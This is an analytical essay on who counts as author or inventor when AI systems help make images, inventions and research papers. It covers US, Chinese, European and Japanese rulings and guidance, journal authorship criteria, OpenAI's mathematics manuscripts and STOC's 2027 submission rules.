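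**Photography.** Both sides rely on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1884. A company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression, so the picture owed its origin to him. Allen concludes that a machine's involvement does not matter and that an author need not physically make the work.

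The Office agrees with both points but says they do not help Allen. Sarony arranged a scene in his studio for the camera to record, whereas Allen described a scene and Midjourney determined what it would look like. Allen also cited research suggesting that Sarony's assistants staged the scene and operated the camera, which would make him look more like someone giving orders. The Office answered, correctly, that the Court had not considered any such help. Even if assistants arranged the draperies, Sarony could see the arrangement and have it changed.

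Allen does have one fair complaint, that a tourist usually gets a copyright in a snapshot that took two seconds, while he gets none for 114 hours of work. Copyright law protects the snapshot because the tourist chose where to stand and when to press the button. The protection extends only to such choices, regardless of how long the work took.

**Chance.** Allen argues that the law has long protected accidental results. He cites a 1951 ruling on engravings in which the judges said that an artist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the result as their own. The Office replies that the ruling concerns a slip in the artist's own work, and that nobody can become the author of another's expression by approving it. It treats randomness as evidence of who decided what, not as a bar to copyright. In Midjourney's documentation, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve pictures of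 green owl-shaped jugs with different shapes, shades and eyes.

Jackson Pollock comes up in this debate because he did not control where every drop of paint landed. The U.S. Copyright Office answers that he chose the colours, layers and placement, and carried out those choices with his own body. Allen has conceded that picking a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. I think the Office has the stronger argument, because Allen had specified almost nothing that varied from one of his pictures to the next.

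Allen compares prompting Midjourney to a film director asking a cameraman for take after take, and notes that the record for retakes of one scene with dialogue is 148. He adds that a director would probably replace a cameraman who needed so many, which tends to support the Office's view that Midjourney was not under Allen's direction. The Office instead compares Midjourney to a commissioned artist. It also quotes Midjourney's guidance to users, which recommends short, simple prompts. According to the guidance, the system will randomise anything left out, and a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

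IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes another of Allen's arguments, that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it had won a state art competition. The prize doesn't help him here, because the Office never said that the picture lacked creativity, only that much of the creativity wasn't his.

The Office's narrowest argument is that Allen refused to disclaim material he did not make. In his own motion, Allen says that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions, which suggests that some of it doesn't. If the court accepts that as a concession, it could uphold the Office's refusal to register the work without deciding whether prompting can ever make someone an author. Allen's main reply has to be that he had nothing to disclaim because the entire picture is his.

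The court does not seem to have ruled yet. Allen asked for judgment without a trial on 25 August 2025, and Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter* records that Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him the following week. The Office filed its own request for judgment on 16 January 2026. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which tracks the case, has no entry after its 20 January report of that request.

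Even if Allen wins, he might not get a certificate directly. The Office argues that the court can only send the application back for reconsideration. If he loses, he might still have rights, since copyright does not depend on registration and American law lets a refused applicant sue for infringement. The court hearing that suit would have to decide for itself what he owned.

### China and the proof of process

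Chinese courts also require an author to be human, but they have been more willing to find one when a work is made with AI. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided a dispute between a Mr Li, who had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a blogger who had used the picture without permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, Li had selected more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments. The court held that copyright protected the picture, with Li as its author, because it was his intellectual achievement and reflected his personalised expression.

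The Beijing judges asked whether a person had invested thought and made personal choices in producing the picture, whereas the US Copyright Office asks who determined what appears in it. The judges therefore counted as authorship much of what the Office calls ideas or compares to rolling dice. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

Later rulings have made such claims harder to prove. A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a chair with butterfly wings. The designer could not produce the original records of making them, and running the prompts again gave different results. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself publicised a case about a picture of a cat-shaped pendant. It dismissed the claim because the claimant offered only a reconstruction made afterwards, not evidence from the time of creation.

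### India, Italy and other countries

Indian law, by contrast, defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created", as Mishra (2026) explains in *Who owns the machine's imagination?*, an opinion column. Read literally, this could cover anyone who types a prompt. Mishra thinks a generic prompt such as "draw a landscape" would probably not be enough, and that the courts still have to decide which prompts qualify.

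In 2020 the Indian Copyright Office registered *Suryast*, the picture in the style of Van Gogh, listing the AI tool as co-author with Ankit Sahni, who had supplied the photograph. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that the Indian office issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later, but Mishra writes that it removed only the AI tool and left Sahni as sole author.

Stephen Thaler also applied in India, naming his AI system DABUS as the author of an artwork. In the country's most recent ruling, the copyright office refused the application after he declined to amend the authorship details (Thyagarajan, *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*). The headline suggests that an application naming a human author might have succeeded, which would be more generous than American practice. Thaler has appealed, and the court has called for a response (Thyagarajan,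 *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*).

The factors in Japan's 2024 guidelines are the amount and content of the user's instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs and any later corrections, though many attempts alone aren't meant to be enough for copyright. South Korea is closer to the United States and protects only what a human changed, added or creatively arranged. Most EU member states agree that AI-generated content can qualify only if the human input was significant.

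Arushi (2026), in *Can AI-generated 'Brainrot' characters qualify as copyright-protected works?*, reports that the Court of Genoa in Italy recently dismissed a claim of this kind, over some "Italian brainrot" characters, a family of absurd figures that spread online. The claimants had not proved that they were the authors or that the characters reflected their own creative contribution. Ownership of another of these characters, Tung Tung Sahur, is also in legal dispute. Brumfiel (2026), in *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*, reports that its maker used seven prompts. Under the American test, the maker is in no worse a position than Allen, who used 624.

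### One picture under two tests

Suppose a shop sells prints of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and Allen could sue it in either country. Under the American test, his 624 rounds of prompting and his choosing among the results give him no copyright. He can own his Photoshop edits if they are original enough, which might still help him, since a shop that copies the finished picture also copies the edits. But he would have to show that the edits were more than tidying up, and the shop could point out in its defense that the figures, the window and the light came from Midjourney.

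Under the approach the Beijing court took in 2023, Allen's prompting alone would probably make him the author, because he chose the subject, the style and the period, and revised his instructions hundreds of times in response to what he saw. He would have difficulty proving this, though, because a general description of his prompts would probably not satisfy the courts that decided the chair and pendant cases. He would have to produce the prompts he has kept secret, preferably with the pictures each one generated.

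A complete log of the 624 rounds would therefore be his best evidence in China, but the U.S. Copyright Office would treat it as a record of how often Midjourney had failed to do what he wanted.

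## Patent offices: who formed the idea

Unlike copyright, a patent protects a working idea however somebody later builds it. Patent offices therefore need to know who came up with the invention, and care little about who drew the diagrams or wrote the application.

### Conception and reduction to practice

American patent law divides inventing into two stages. Conception is the mental part, in which the inventor forms "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", a definition that courts took from an 1890 treatise. Reduction to practice is the physical part, in which someone makes the thing or carries out the process and finds that it works. Only conception makes someone an inventor. A technician who builds a machine exactly as an engineer described it has reduced the engineer's invention to practice, but the engineer is still the only inventor.

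The current guidance from the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), restates the case law. An inventor must have a particular solution to the problem, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation, and the inventor must be able to describe it precisely.

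An inventor does not have to know that the idea will work. In a long dispute over who first invented a form of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, the USPTO's appeal board ruled for Feng Zhang of the Broad Institute because the rival scientists at the University of California had not known whether their method would carry over from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, to eukaryotes, which include plants and animals. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit set that decision aside because the board had confused conception with reduction to practice (Morrison Foerster, *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP*). DLA Piper (2025) places the confidence an inventor needs somewhere between a "general hope" and scientific certainty.

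This test is difficult to apply in chemistry and biology, where the behavior of a new compound or organism is often hard to predict. Courts accept that in such fields conception sometimes happens only when an experiment succeeds. In one case, inventors hoped that a genetically altered yeast would produce antigen particles of a certain size, and the Federal Circuit held that this hope was not conception.

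### The 2024 guidance and the Pannu factors

The USPTO first dealt with AI-assisted inventions in detail in February 2024. It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case, which courts use to decide which members of a team are joint inventors. The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) sets out the three Pannu factors. Each person must:

1. play a significant part in conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
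2. add something whose quality is more than trivial beside the invention as a whole;
3. do more than tell the real inventors what people in the field already know.

A person who fails any of the three factors does not qualify as an inventor. Reduction to practice counts under the first factor only in unpredictable fields where it can happen at the same time as conception.

The 2024 guidance applied these factors even to one person working alone with an AI system. In effect, the USPTO treated the AI system as a colleague whose work might leave the human with too small a share to count as an inventor. It also conceded that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor. The person had to satisfy the factors for every claim, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers.

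The USPTO added rules of thumb for deciding who counted as an inventor. Giving an AI system a problem would not normally be enough, but wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Designing or training a system to solve a specific problem could also be enough. Recognising that an output was valuable did not necessarily make someone an inventor, and neither did owning or overseeing the system.

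The USPTO's hypothetical case *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, published with the guidance, shows how these rules could divide a team into inventors and non-inventors. Marisa, a professor, wants a prostate cancer drug. Raghu, an AI expert, runs about 20,000 known compounds through a ready-made model that predicts how strongly each will bind to a protein, and Marisa takes the best six. She and Naz, a postdoctoral fellow, make and test them, find that the most promising one also binds to unintended targets, and alter its structure. Marisa and Naz are the inventors of the altered compound. Raghu is not, because he exercised only ordinary skill, and neither is Lauren, who trained the model for general use.

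In a second version, Raghu builds a new AI system for this problem, and Marisa defines the properties it should optimise. The system then outputs the winning molecule. Raghu and Marisa are the inventors, although neither drew the structure, because the USPTO regarded the system they had built as an essential building block of the molecule.

### Why the USPTO withdrew it

In November 2025 the USPTO, under a new director, John Squires, rescinded all of the 2024 guidance. Its main reason was that the Pannu factors are meant to determine which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor, so the factors do not apply when one person works with AI. They still apply among the humans when several people work together.

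The USPTO now treats AI systems as "analogous to laboratory equipment", computer software or research databases. It relies on older cases that held that inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others" without sharing the credit. One is the 1853 case about Samuel Morse's telegraph, in which the Supreme Court said it made no difference whether an inventor had learned from books or from talking to experts.

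A person who used AI must meet the same standard as any other inventor. She must have had in mind every feature the claim recites, clearly enough that making the invention would take only ordinary skill.

John Lanza of the law firm Foley Hoag, writing for companies that file such applications, expects this threshold to be lower and more flexible (Lanza (2025), *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions*). That seems right if examiners no longer weigh the human's share against the machine's. But the new standard is more demanding in one respect, because a joint inventor need only contribute a significant part of the idea, whereas a sole inventor must form all of it.

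Much therefore depends on whether an AI system's idea counts as a person's own once she adopts it. The USPTO accepts that AI tools may "generate ideas", but says they remain tools of the human "who conceived the claimed invention". This assumes that the human conceived the invention, which is the point in dispute. The patent attorney Jonathan Osha says the hard case is a person who only entered a prompt, and he calls American law on this unclear (Osha, *USPTO、AI 支援発明者認定の新ガイダンスを公表し、２０２４年ガイダンスを全面撤回*).

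### Fifty candidate molecules

Suppose a chemist asks an AI model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The model returns fifty new structures. She makes and tests them, picks the one that works best, and applies for a patent on it.

A researcher who asks an AI for a molecule with only a goal in mind has not conceived the molecule under either the 2024 or the 2025 guidance. Under the 2024 version, she could have earned some credit for a prompt that narrowed the answer a good deal, for example by specifying the part of the protein to target and the chemical family to use. Under the 2025 version, that detail would presumably help her only if getting from the prompt to the molecule took only routine work.

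Once she receives the model's list of fifty molecules, she can describe each one exactly, and a competent chemist might be able to make any of them. Under the CRISPR ruling she does not have to know that a molecule works, but fifty untested possibilities look more like a research plan than a settled solution. The structures also came from the model. If a human colleague had designed them and sent her the list, the colleague would be the inventor.

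Testing is mostly reduction to practice, so routine tests would not make her an inventor under either version. In 2024 the USPTO recognised that a successful experiment sometimes can make someone an inventor. It cited a scientist who found protein sequences with an automated database search, then ran experiments to see which tumours produced the protein. A court accepted him as a joint inventor of a cancer treatment.

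Once the researcher has picked one molecule, she has a definite and permanent idea of it, because she knows its structure, how to make it and that it works. Under the 2024 guidance she would still have to show that she contributed enough to that idea. If she ran standard tests and picked the molecule with the highest score, she would probably fail. If she altered the molecule as Marisa and Naz did, she would pass.

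The 2025 guidance supports two answers to whether she is the inventor. One is that she is, because the complete idea is in her mind, no other person had it first, and nobody credits a measuring instrument with a discovery. The other is that she isn't, because conception means forming the idea, not merely receiving it. The guidance's comparison of AI to laboratory equipment favours the first answer, and an examiner who follows it will probably let her application through. A court might decide otherwise, because the guidance doesn't bind judges, and they define conception.

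No one can patent a molecule that no person conceived. The USPTO said in 2024 that the applicant would have to cancel or amend such a claim, because there was no other inventor to name. The current guidance does not discuss this outcome, but the statute still requires an inventor. The chemist could patent something narrower that she devised, such as a modified version or a new way of making the molecule. That could be a poor substitute for a drug company, since a patent on one manufacturing method doesn't stop a rival who finds another.

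### Germany, Europe and Japan

The chemist would have an easier time in Germany. In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice considered several ways Stephen Thaler had proposed to describe the origin of his fractal food container. It rejected naming DABUS as the inventor, naming nobody, and naming Thaler while the description credited DABUS. It accepted an entry that named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

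In Germany, a human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it is not inventive in itself. The judges left open how much that requires. They listed owning the system, training it, starting the search and selecting among its results as possibilities on which scholars disagree. They saw no need to decide because, in their view, no system yet searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence. Requiring only some human preparation or influence is a very weak condition, which even an AI agent meets if somebody built it and switched it on.

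The court accepted Thaler's entry as a valid way to fill in the form but did not find that he had invented the container. It added that nobody could verify the entry's legal correctness during the application procedure.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court went further in June 2025 and set out a test for inventorship. According to its *Press release regarding judgment B-2532/2024* (2025), a person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI system's data processing, recognising the result as a patentable invention and applying for the patent. Recognition is central here, although it counted for little at the USPTO in 2024. The chemist would meet that requirement through the tests.

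Thaler failed at the European Patent Office (EPO) because of a statement he attached to his form. He named himself on the form, but the statement said that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), the EPO's board of appeal agreed that some person with a causal contribution can usually be found, but held that his papers contradicted each other. Changing the statement to say that he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention did not help. He finally offered a form with only his own name on it, but it was too late. According to CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, that form would apparently have solved the problem.

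Japan's courts have ruled out patents for inventions made by no human, but have not settled which people count as inventors. The Intellectual Property High Court held in January 2025 that only inventions made by a natural person are patentable, and the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, as SOFTIC, a Japanese software-information foundation, reports. A government programme from 2025, summarised by Yabe (2025) in *AI as an Inventor of Patents*, mentions people who train or fine-tune a system, write prompts or review outputs as possible inventors. The chemist did two of those things. A study for the Japan Patent Office separates inventions made using AI, such as a drug developed more efficiently, from inventions that AI generates autonomously, and her molecule could fall into either category.

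### A signature that offices seldom check

The USPTO presumes that the people who sign the inventor's oath or declaration are the actual inventors, but examiners can demand more information if they have reason to doubt it. Applicants must volunteer evidence that would defeat their application. In 2024 the USPTO said this could include evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's contribution. It also said that applicants rarely need to submit anything about inventorship. The EPO does not verify the named inventor, and in principle neither does the German office.

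Inventorship is seriously tested only later, if at all. A company accused of infringing an American patent can argue that the named inventor didn't conceive the invention, and can demand laboratory notebooks and prompt logs to prove it. The law firm Cooley expects such attacks on antibody patents that rely heavily on AI, and its *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) advises applicants to be ready to demonstrate the specific human contributions. The remedies that the German court described are for people who say they are the true inventor, so they do little when the rival contributor is a machine, which cannot bring a claim.

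One objection to this system is that it invites people to claim they conceived inventions they did not. PhilTech Talks' *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI* argues that courts formally keep the requirement of human intellectual creation while human contributions become increasingly nominal. Thaler's experience at the EPO supports this. He lost because he volunteered that he had not invented the container, and a less candid applicant with the same facts would have got past that stage.

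Defenders of the rule can reply that the problem is older than AI. Patent offices have never been able to tell whether a professor took an idea from a student, and they rely on penalties to keep applicants honest. Thaler told the EPO that he had added his explanation partly because falsely claiming to be an inventor is a crime in many jurisdictions, including the United States. The German judges also thought it reasonable to ask applicants for a truthful answer, because under their loose test there is nearly always a human to name.

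That last point doesn't apply in the United States, where the chemist must swear to something much more specific than having influenced the result. There the reply depends mostly on the threat of litigation. It is fairly convincing for a successful drug, because competitors have a strong reason to look for a flaw in the patent. It is much less convincing for a patent that its owner never takes to court, because nobody may ever ask to see the prompts.

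## Journals and conferences: contribution and accountability

The prompts behind a patent may never become public if no one challenges the patent in court. A scientific paper has a more demanding audience because other researchers build on it, and journals expect its authors both to have contributed to it and to take responsibility for it.

### The four criteria

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) turns these expectations into a checklist. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must:

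1. contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. draft the work or review it critically for important intellectual content;
3. give final approval to the version that the journal publishes;
4. agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity.

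Anyone who meets all four criteria should be an author, and contributors who miss one should be acknowledged instead. Raising money, general supervision of a research group or correcting the English is not enough for authorship. Everyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet the others, so senior researchers may not exclude a junior colleague by never showing her the draft.

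An AI system can do much of what the first two criteria describe, such as designing a simulation, analysing the results and writing the draft. It is more doubtful whether it can meet the third, which requires approval. A system can produce the words "I approve this version", but a person's approval matters because she could have refused and will have to live with the consequences.

An AI system fails the fourth criterion, accountability, which is why journals refuse to list one as an author. An accountable author may have to reply to a critic two years after publication, hand over data, sign a correction or face an investigation by her university. An AI system could help with the reply, if its developer still offered the same model, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds that questioning an AI agent about its work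 may not help much, because its answers may not reflect how it reached the result.

### What the January 2026 section requires

In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. Authors must tell the journal at submission whether they used AI, and describe how in both the cover letter and the paper. They report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and the use of AI to collect data, analyse them or make figures in the methods section. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, they should also name the tool and its purpose.

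Authors are responsible for everything the AI system produced. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, they should review and edit its output, be able to state that the text and images contain no plagiarism, and give full citations for quoted material. They may not cite an AI system as an author, or AI-generated material as a primary source. If a chatbot's output includes the claim that a drug halves the death rate, the authors have to find and cite the trial itself. Failing to disclose AI use can lead to a correction, and in some circumstances journals may treat it as misconduct.

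In the same month, ICMJE (2026) also added that all authors should be able to review the data behind a study's results. The addition does not mention AI, but someone who takes responsibility for an analysis that an AI system ran could hardly check it without the data.

The ICMJE leaves enforcement mostly to others. The authors decide among themselves who meets the four criteria, and if they can't agree, the institution where they did the work should investigate. Editors are not supposed to arbitrate. Journals will therefore usually accept a person's claim that she contributed substantially.

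### Where publishers agree and where they differ

*Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of journal editors at a statistics conference in August. Like the ICMJE, the editors agreed that an AI system cannot be an author, that the named humans remain responsible, and that authors should disclose any significant AI help, but the rules they described varied considerably in detail.

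| Journal or publisher | What authors disclose | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA*, a medical journal | Tool, version, developer, date, purpose and the content affected | No AI drafting of opinion articles, letters or replies to reviewers, and no AI clinical images |
| Wiley | AI that substantially edits, develops or translates any part | Exempts basic spelling and grammar help |
| American Statistical Association | That they used AI, and for which part | |
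| *Journal of Data Science* | Tool, version and purpose | Authors must validate accuracy, originality and integrity |
| *Annals of Statistics* | No AI-specific rule as of August 2026 | General standards on authorship and integrity apply |

One researcher in the audience had consulted many AI models in about a hundred exchanges while formulating a statistical model, and could no longer reconstruct which system had suggested what. Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, advised saying exactly that. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at *JAMA*, considered the tools, versions, prompts and dates essential for evaluating and reproducing the work. Mark Glickman, who chaired the panel, added that someone who tries many models and reports the one that looks best can easily overstate the evidence for it. The researcher could probably satisfy the statistical association's rule but not *JAMA*'s.

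The editors also disagreed about using AI for ideas. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, welcomed AI help with language but had reservations about using it to generate research ideas or whole papers. Jun Yan of the *Journal of Data Science* would also allow help with proofs and ideas because, in his experience, humans still lead that work. His co-editor would rather limit such help.

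FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text from its 2026 papers and allowed only disclosed help with things like grammar. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors may use AI to create content for the 2027 conference if they disclose it and take full responsibility. The account of the editors' panel would have broken the 2026 rule, because its authors disclose that OpenAI's Codex helped to draft it. They also say that they checked the remarks attributed to speakers against a transcript.

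### When nobody meets all four criteria

These rules work well enough when a person did the research and AI helped. Suppose instead that a mathematician gives an AI system an open problem from a published list in a single prompt, and the system returns a finished manuscript. She reads it carefully, finds no mistakes and submits it.

She meets the second criterion because critical review counts as an alternative to drafting, and she can approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. But it is hard to see what she contributed under the first criterion, since somebody else posed the problem and the AI system found the method and the proof. The system did contribute, but it cannot be accountable, so on a strict reading of the criteria the paper has no author.

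If we more generously counted her checking as "interpretation", one careful reading of the paper would satisfy both the first and second criteria, and the first would exclude almost nobody who reads the paper. The ICMJE wrote its criteria for medical research, where a human is likely to have done something substantial because there are usually data to collect and patients to recruit. Mathematics has no similar work that makes a substantial human contribution likely.

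At the editors' panel, an audience member asked who should get the credit when a powerful AI system produces correct and creative research. Wang and another editor, Minge Xie, accepted that AI may eventually supply a major share of a paper's intellectual content and that current authorship rules do not account for this. The panel did not resolve the question.

The chemist in the patent example faced a similar problem, but with different consequences. Everyone is free to use a molecule that nobody can patent, which may be good for the public, whereas an ordinary journal can't publish a correct proof that nobody may sign as its author.

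### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of them took only one prompt.

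Typing those prompts would hardly count as a substantial contribution. The people who built the model have a better claim, but the ICMJE's criteria concern contributions to the particular paper, and a general-purpose model is closer to an instrument. The USPTO reasoned similarly in its 2024 example, where it did not count the person who trained a general model as an inventor of the cancer drug.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier and smaller release, reports that the company's model found the arguments, people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The people who prepared the manuscripts could satisfy the second criterion more easily than the first.

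OpenAI behaved as an accountable author should in one respect. It withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). An organisation can therefore correct work that its staff did not devise, but correcting a known error is much easier than understanding 722 manuscripts. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). Mo proposes that papers should specify which human is responsible for checking each AI contribution. For a release of this size, this would show how much of it anyone had vouched for.

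Computer checking makes some of this vouching unnecessary. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Mo uses mathematics as an example of a field where it doesn't matter if an idea comes from an opaque source, because a proof can justify the result. But a computer can correctly verify a theorem that differs slightly from the one in the paper's title. Someone still has to confirm that the formal version matches the paper, as Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter from early-career geoscientists.

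### Credit for earlier work

Checking a proof by computer also doesn't show whose ideas it uses. In late October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) complained that the earlier human work the proof rests on had not received proper credit.

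This complaint is about attribution, a separate matter from who belongs on the byline. The ICMJE's rules would at least make clear who is at fault, because they require humans to make sure that AI-generated text attributes its sources properly. This is hard in practice. A mathematician who adapts a colleague's technique usually remembers where she learned it, but someone who receives a finished proof from an AI system has to work out where its ideas came from by reading it, which takes more knowledge of the field than writing the prompt did.

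Citation rules help even less with unpublished work. In September an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research overshadowed the announcement. Readers can't look up an unpublished source, so they would have to rely on each side's account. The article also describes a wider worry about whether researchers can safely use the leading AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

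### The STOC experiment

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, selects papers much as a journal does. The programme committee for its 2027 meeting changed the rules because AI tools now let people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that the committee wants to avoid talks at which authors can't answer basic questions about their papers.

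All listed authors must be human and take full responsibility, and nobody may appear on more than five submissions. Submissions are now public and carry their authors' names, which reviewers previously did not see. The committee's reasons are that authors should stand behind their work, that reviewers' conflicts of interest are easier to spot, and that reviewers can use AI on a public paper without breaching confidentiality. Authors may use AI in their research and writing but must disclose any substantive use.

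The most unusual requirement is a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides and editing, but a visible human author must give the talk. The video can't correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

Submissions rose despite the limit of five, though they might have risen much more without it. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. STOC's public list has 1,665. Other computer science conferences have relied on quotas alone. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from authors who have never published at a major AI conference. CVPR, a computer vision conference, allows 25, or one if nobody on the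 author list has the publication record to serve as a reviewer. These quotas treat a publication record as a sign of competence, so they restrict capable newcomers as much as careless ones. A video lets newcomers show that they understand their subject.

### From producing a result to explaining it

Under the STOC rules, the mathematician who used a single prompt still seems to qualify as an author if she has studied the proof until she can present it and discloses that an AI system found it. She would qualify because she now understands the proof, even though she did not produce it.

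A test of understanding is a good way to identify people who can vouch for a result, but a poor way to decide who deserves credit for it. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, is an example. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called the proof the crown jewel of OpenAI's release. His colleague Dana Moshkovitz studied it with several other experts and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then gave two whiteboard talks on it. Aaronson thinks she probably understands the proof as well as anyone does. She could easily pass a test of understanding, but she did not find the proof.

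Hiring committees also need to know who deserves credit. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty who want committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test how well candidates understand those works, for example in a talk at the blackboard. Theoretical computer scientists list authors alphabetically, so bylines have never shown who did what. AI disclosures may not help much, since Fortnow expects people to word them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge candidates.

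Sophie Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European institutions already judge applicants on three papers the applicants choose. This removes the reward for publishing many papers. But young researchers still don't know how a committee will judge a strong paper if it knows the applicant did not come up with the proofs, which is one of the worries she describes.

### Objections

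A recorded talk is a weak test of understanding. The committee worried about authors who can't answer questions, but nobody can question a video. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand nothing. Authors could also read out an AI-written script. Fortnow's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, suggests that such a script would be easy to spot and that faking the whole video would cost too much for now. Neither is likely to stay true for long. A blackboard talk with questions avoids most of these problems, but a committee can't hold 1,665 of them.

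Fortnow also worries that videos may be unfair to people who are not native speakers of English and may bring reviewers' unconscious biases into play. When an audience member at the editors' panel suggested that authors defend their papers in public, Glickman raised a similar concern, that some good researchers are not confident speakers. STOC says that production quality won't count and that reviewers will still mainly judge the written paper. But the objection is much stronger because STOC's video instructions also let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, "with no consideration of the technical merits of the paper".

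Some of the rules may also backfire. The limit of five could hurt students whose advisor has already used up the allowance. Because submissions are now public, authors may hold back early results until they or an AI have worked out the extensions, which would defeat part of the purpose.

A more basic objection is that a theorem can be correct even if its author can't explain it. Xie argued along similar lines at the editors' panel that journals can't police AI use and should judge papers on their merits, although he also wanted transparency and human ownership of the intellectual work. STOC can reply that a conference exists partly so that people can learn from each other, which requires speakers who understand their subject. This reply is weaker for journals and weaker still for online archives.

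Yan would like an experimental journal with no restrictions on AI use. The panel thought such a journal might work more like a curated collection than a system of authorship, with editors asking only whether a result adds to knowledge. The mathematician's paper could appear there without anyone having to pretend she wrote it. The journal would still need someone to withdraw the paper if it turned out to contain a sign error.

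## Award bodies: how much of the work must be human

Some prizes already admit AI-generated material and ask entrants to explain how they made the work, much like the journal Yan would like to try. Other prizes refuse it altogether. The Grammys and the Oscars are in between. They allow AI to contribute, but a human must have done enough of whatever the prize rewards.

### Prizes that refuse AI-generated material

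Organisers sometimes tighten their rules after a largely AI-generated work wins. In 2025 AlphaPolis, a Japanese web-fiction publisher, gave the grand prize in its fantasy contest to a novel whose author said that generative AI had made a large majority of it. Yu records in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that AlphaPolis later cancelled the print edition and a manga adaptation, and changed its rules. The novel had also won the readers' choice award, so AlphaPolis is unlikely to have acted because readers disliked it.

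A Singapore poetry competition for migrant writers announced eight winners in 2024, then recalled the whole list because the organisers concluded that AI had generated three of the winning entries. The same year, Poetry.com changed the results of two monthly contests, saying the winners had made their poems "with assistance" from AI.

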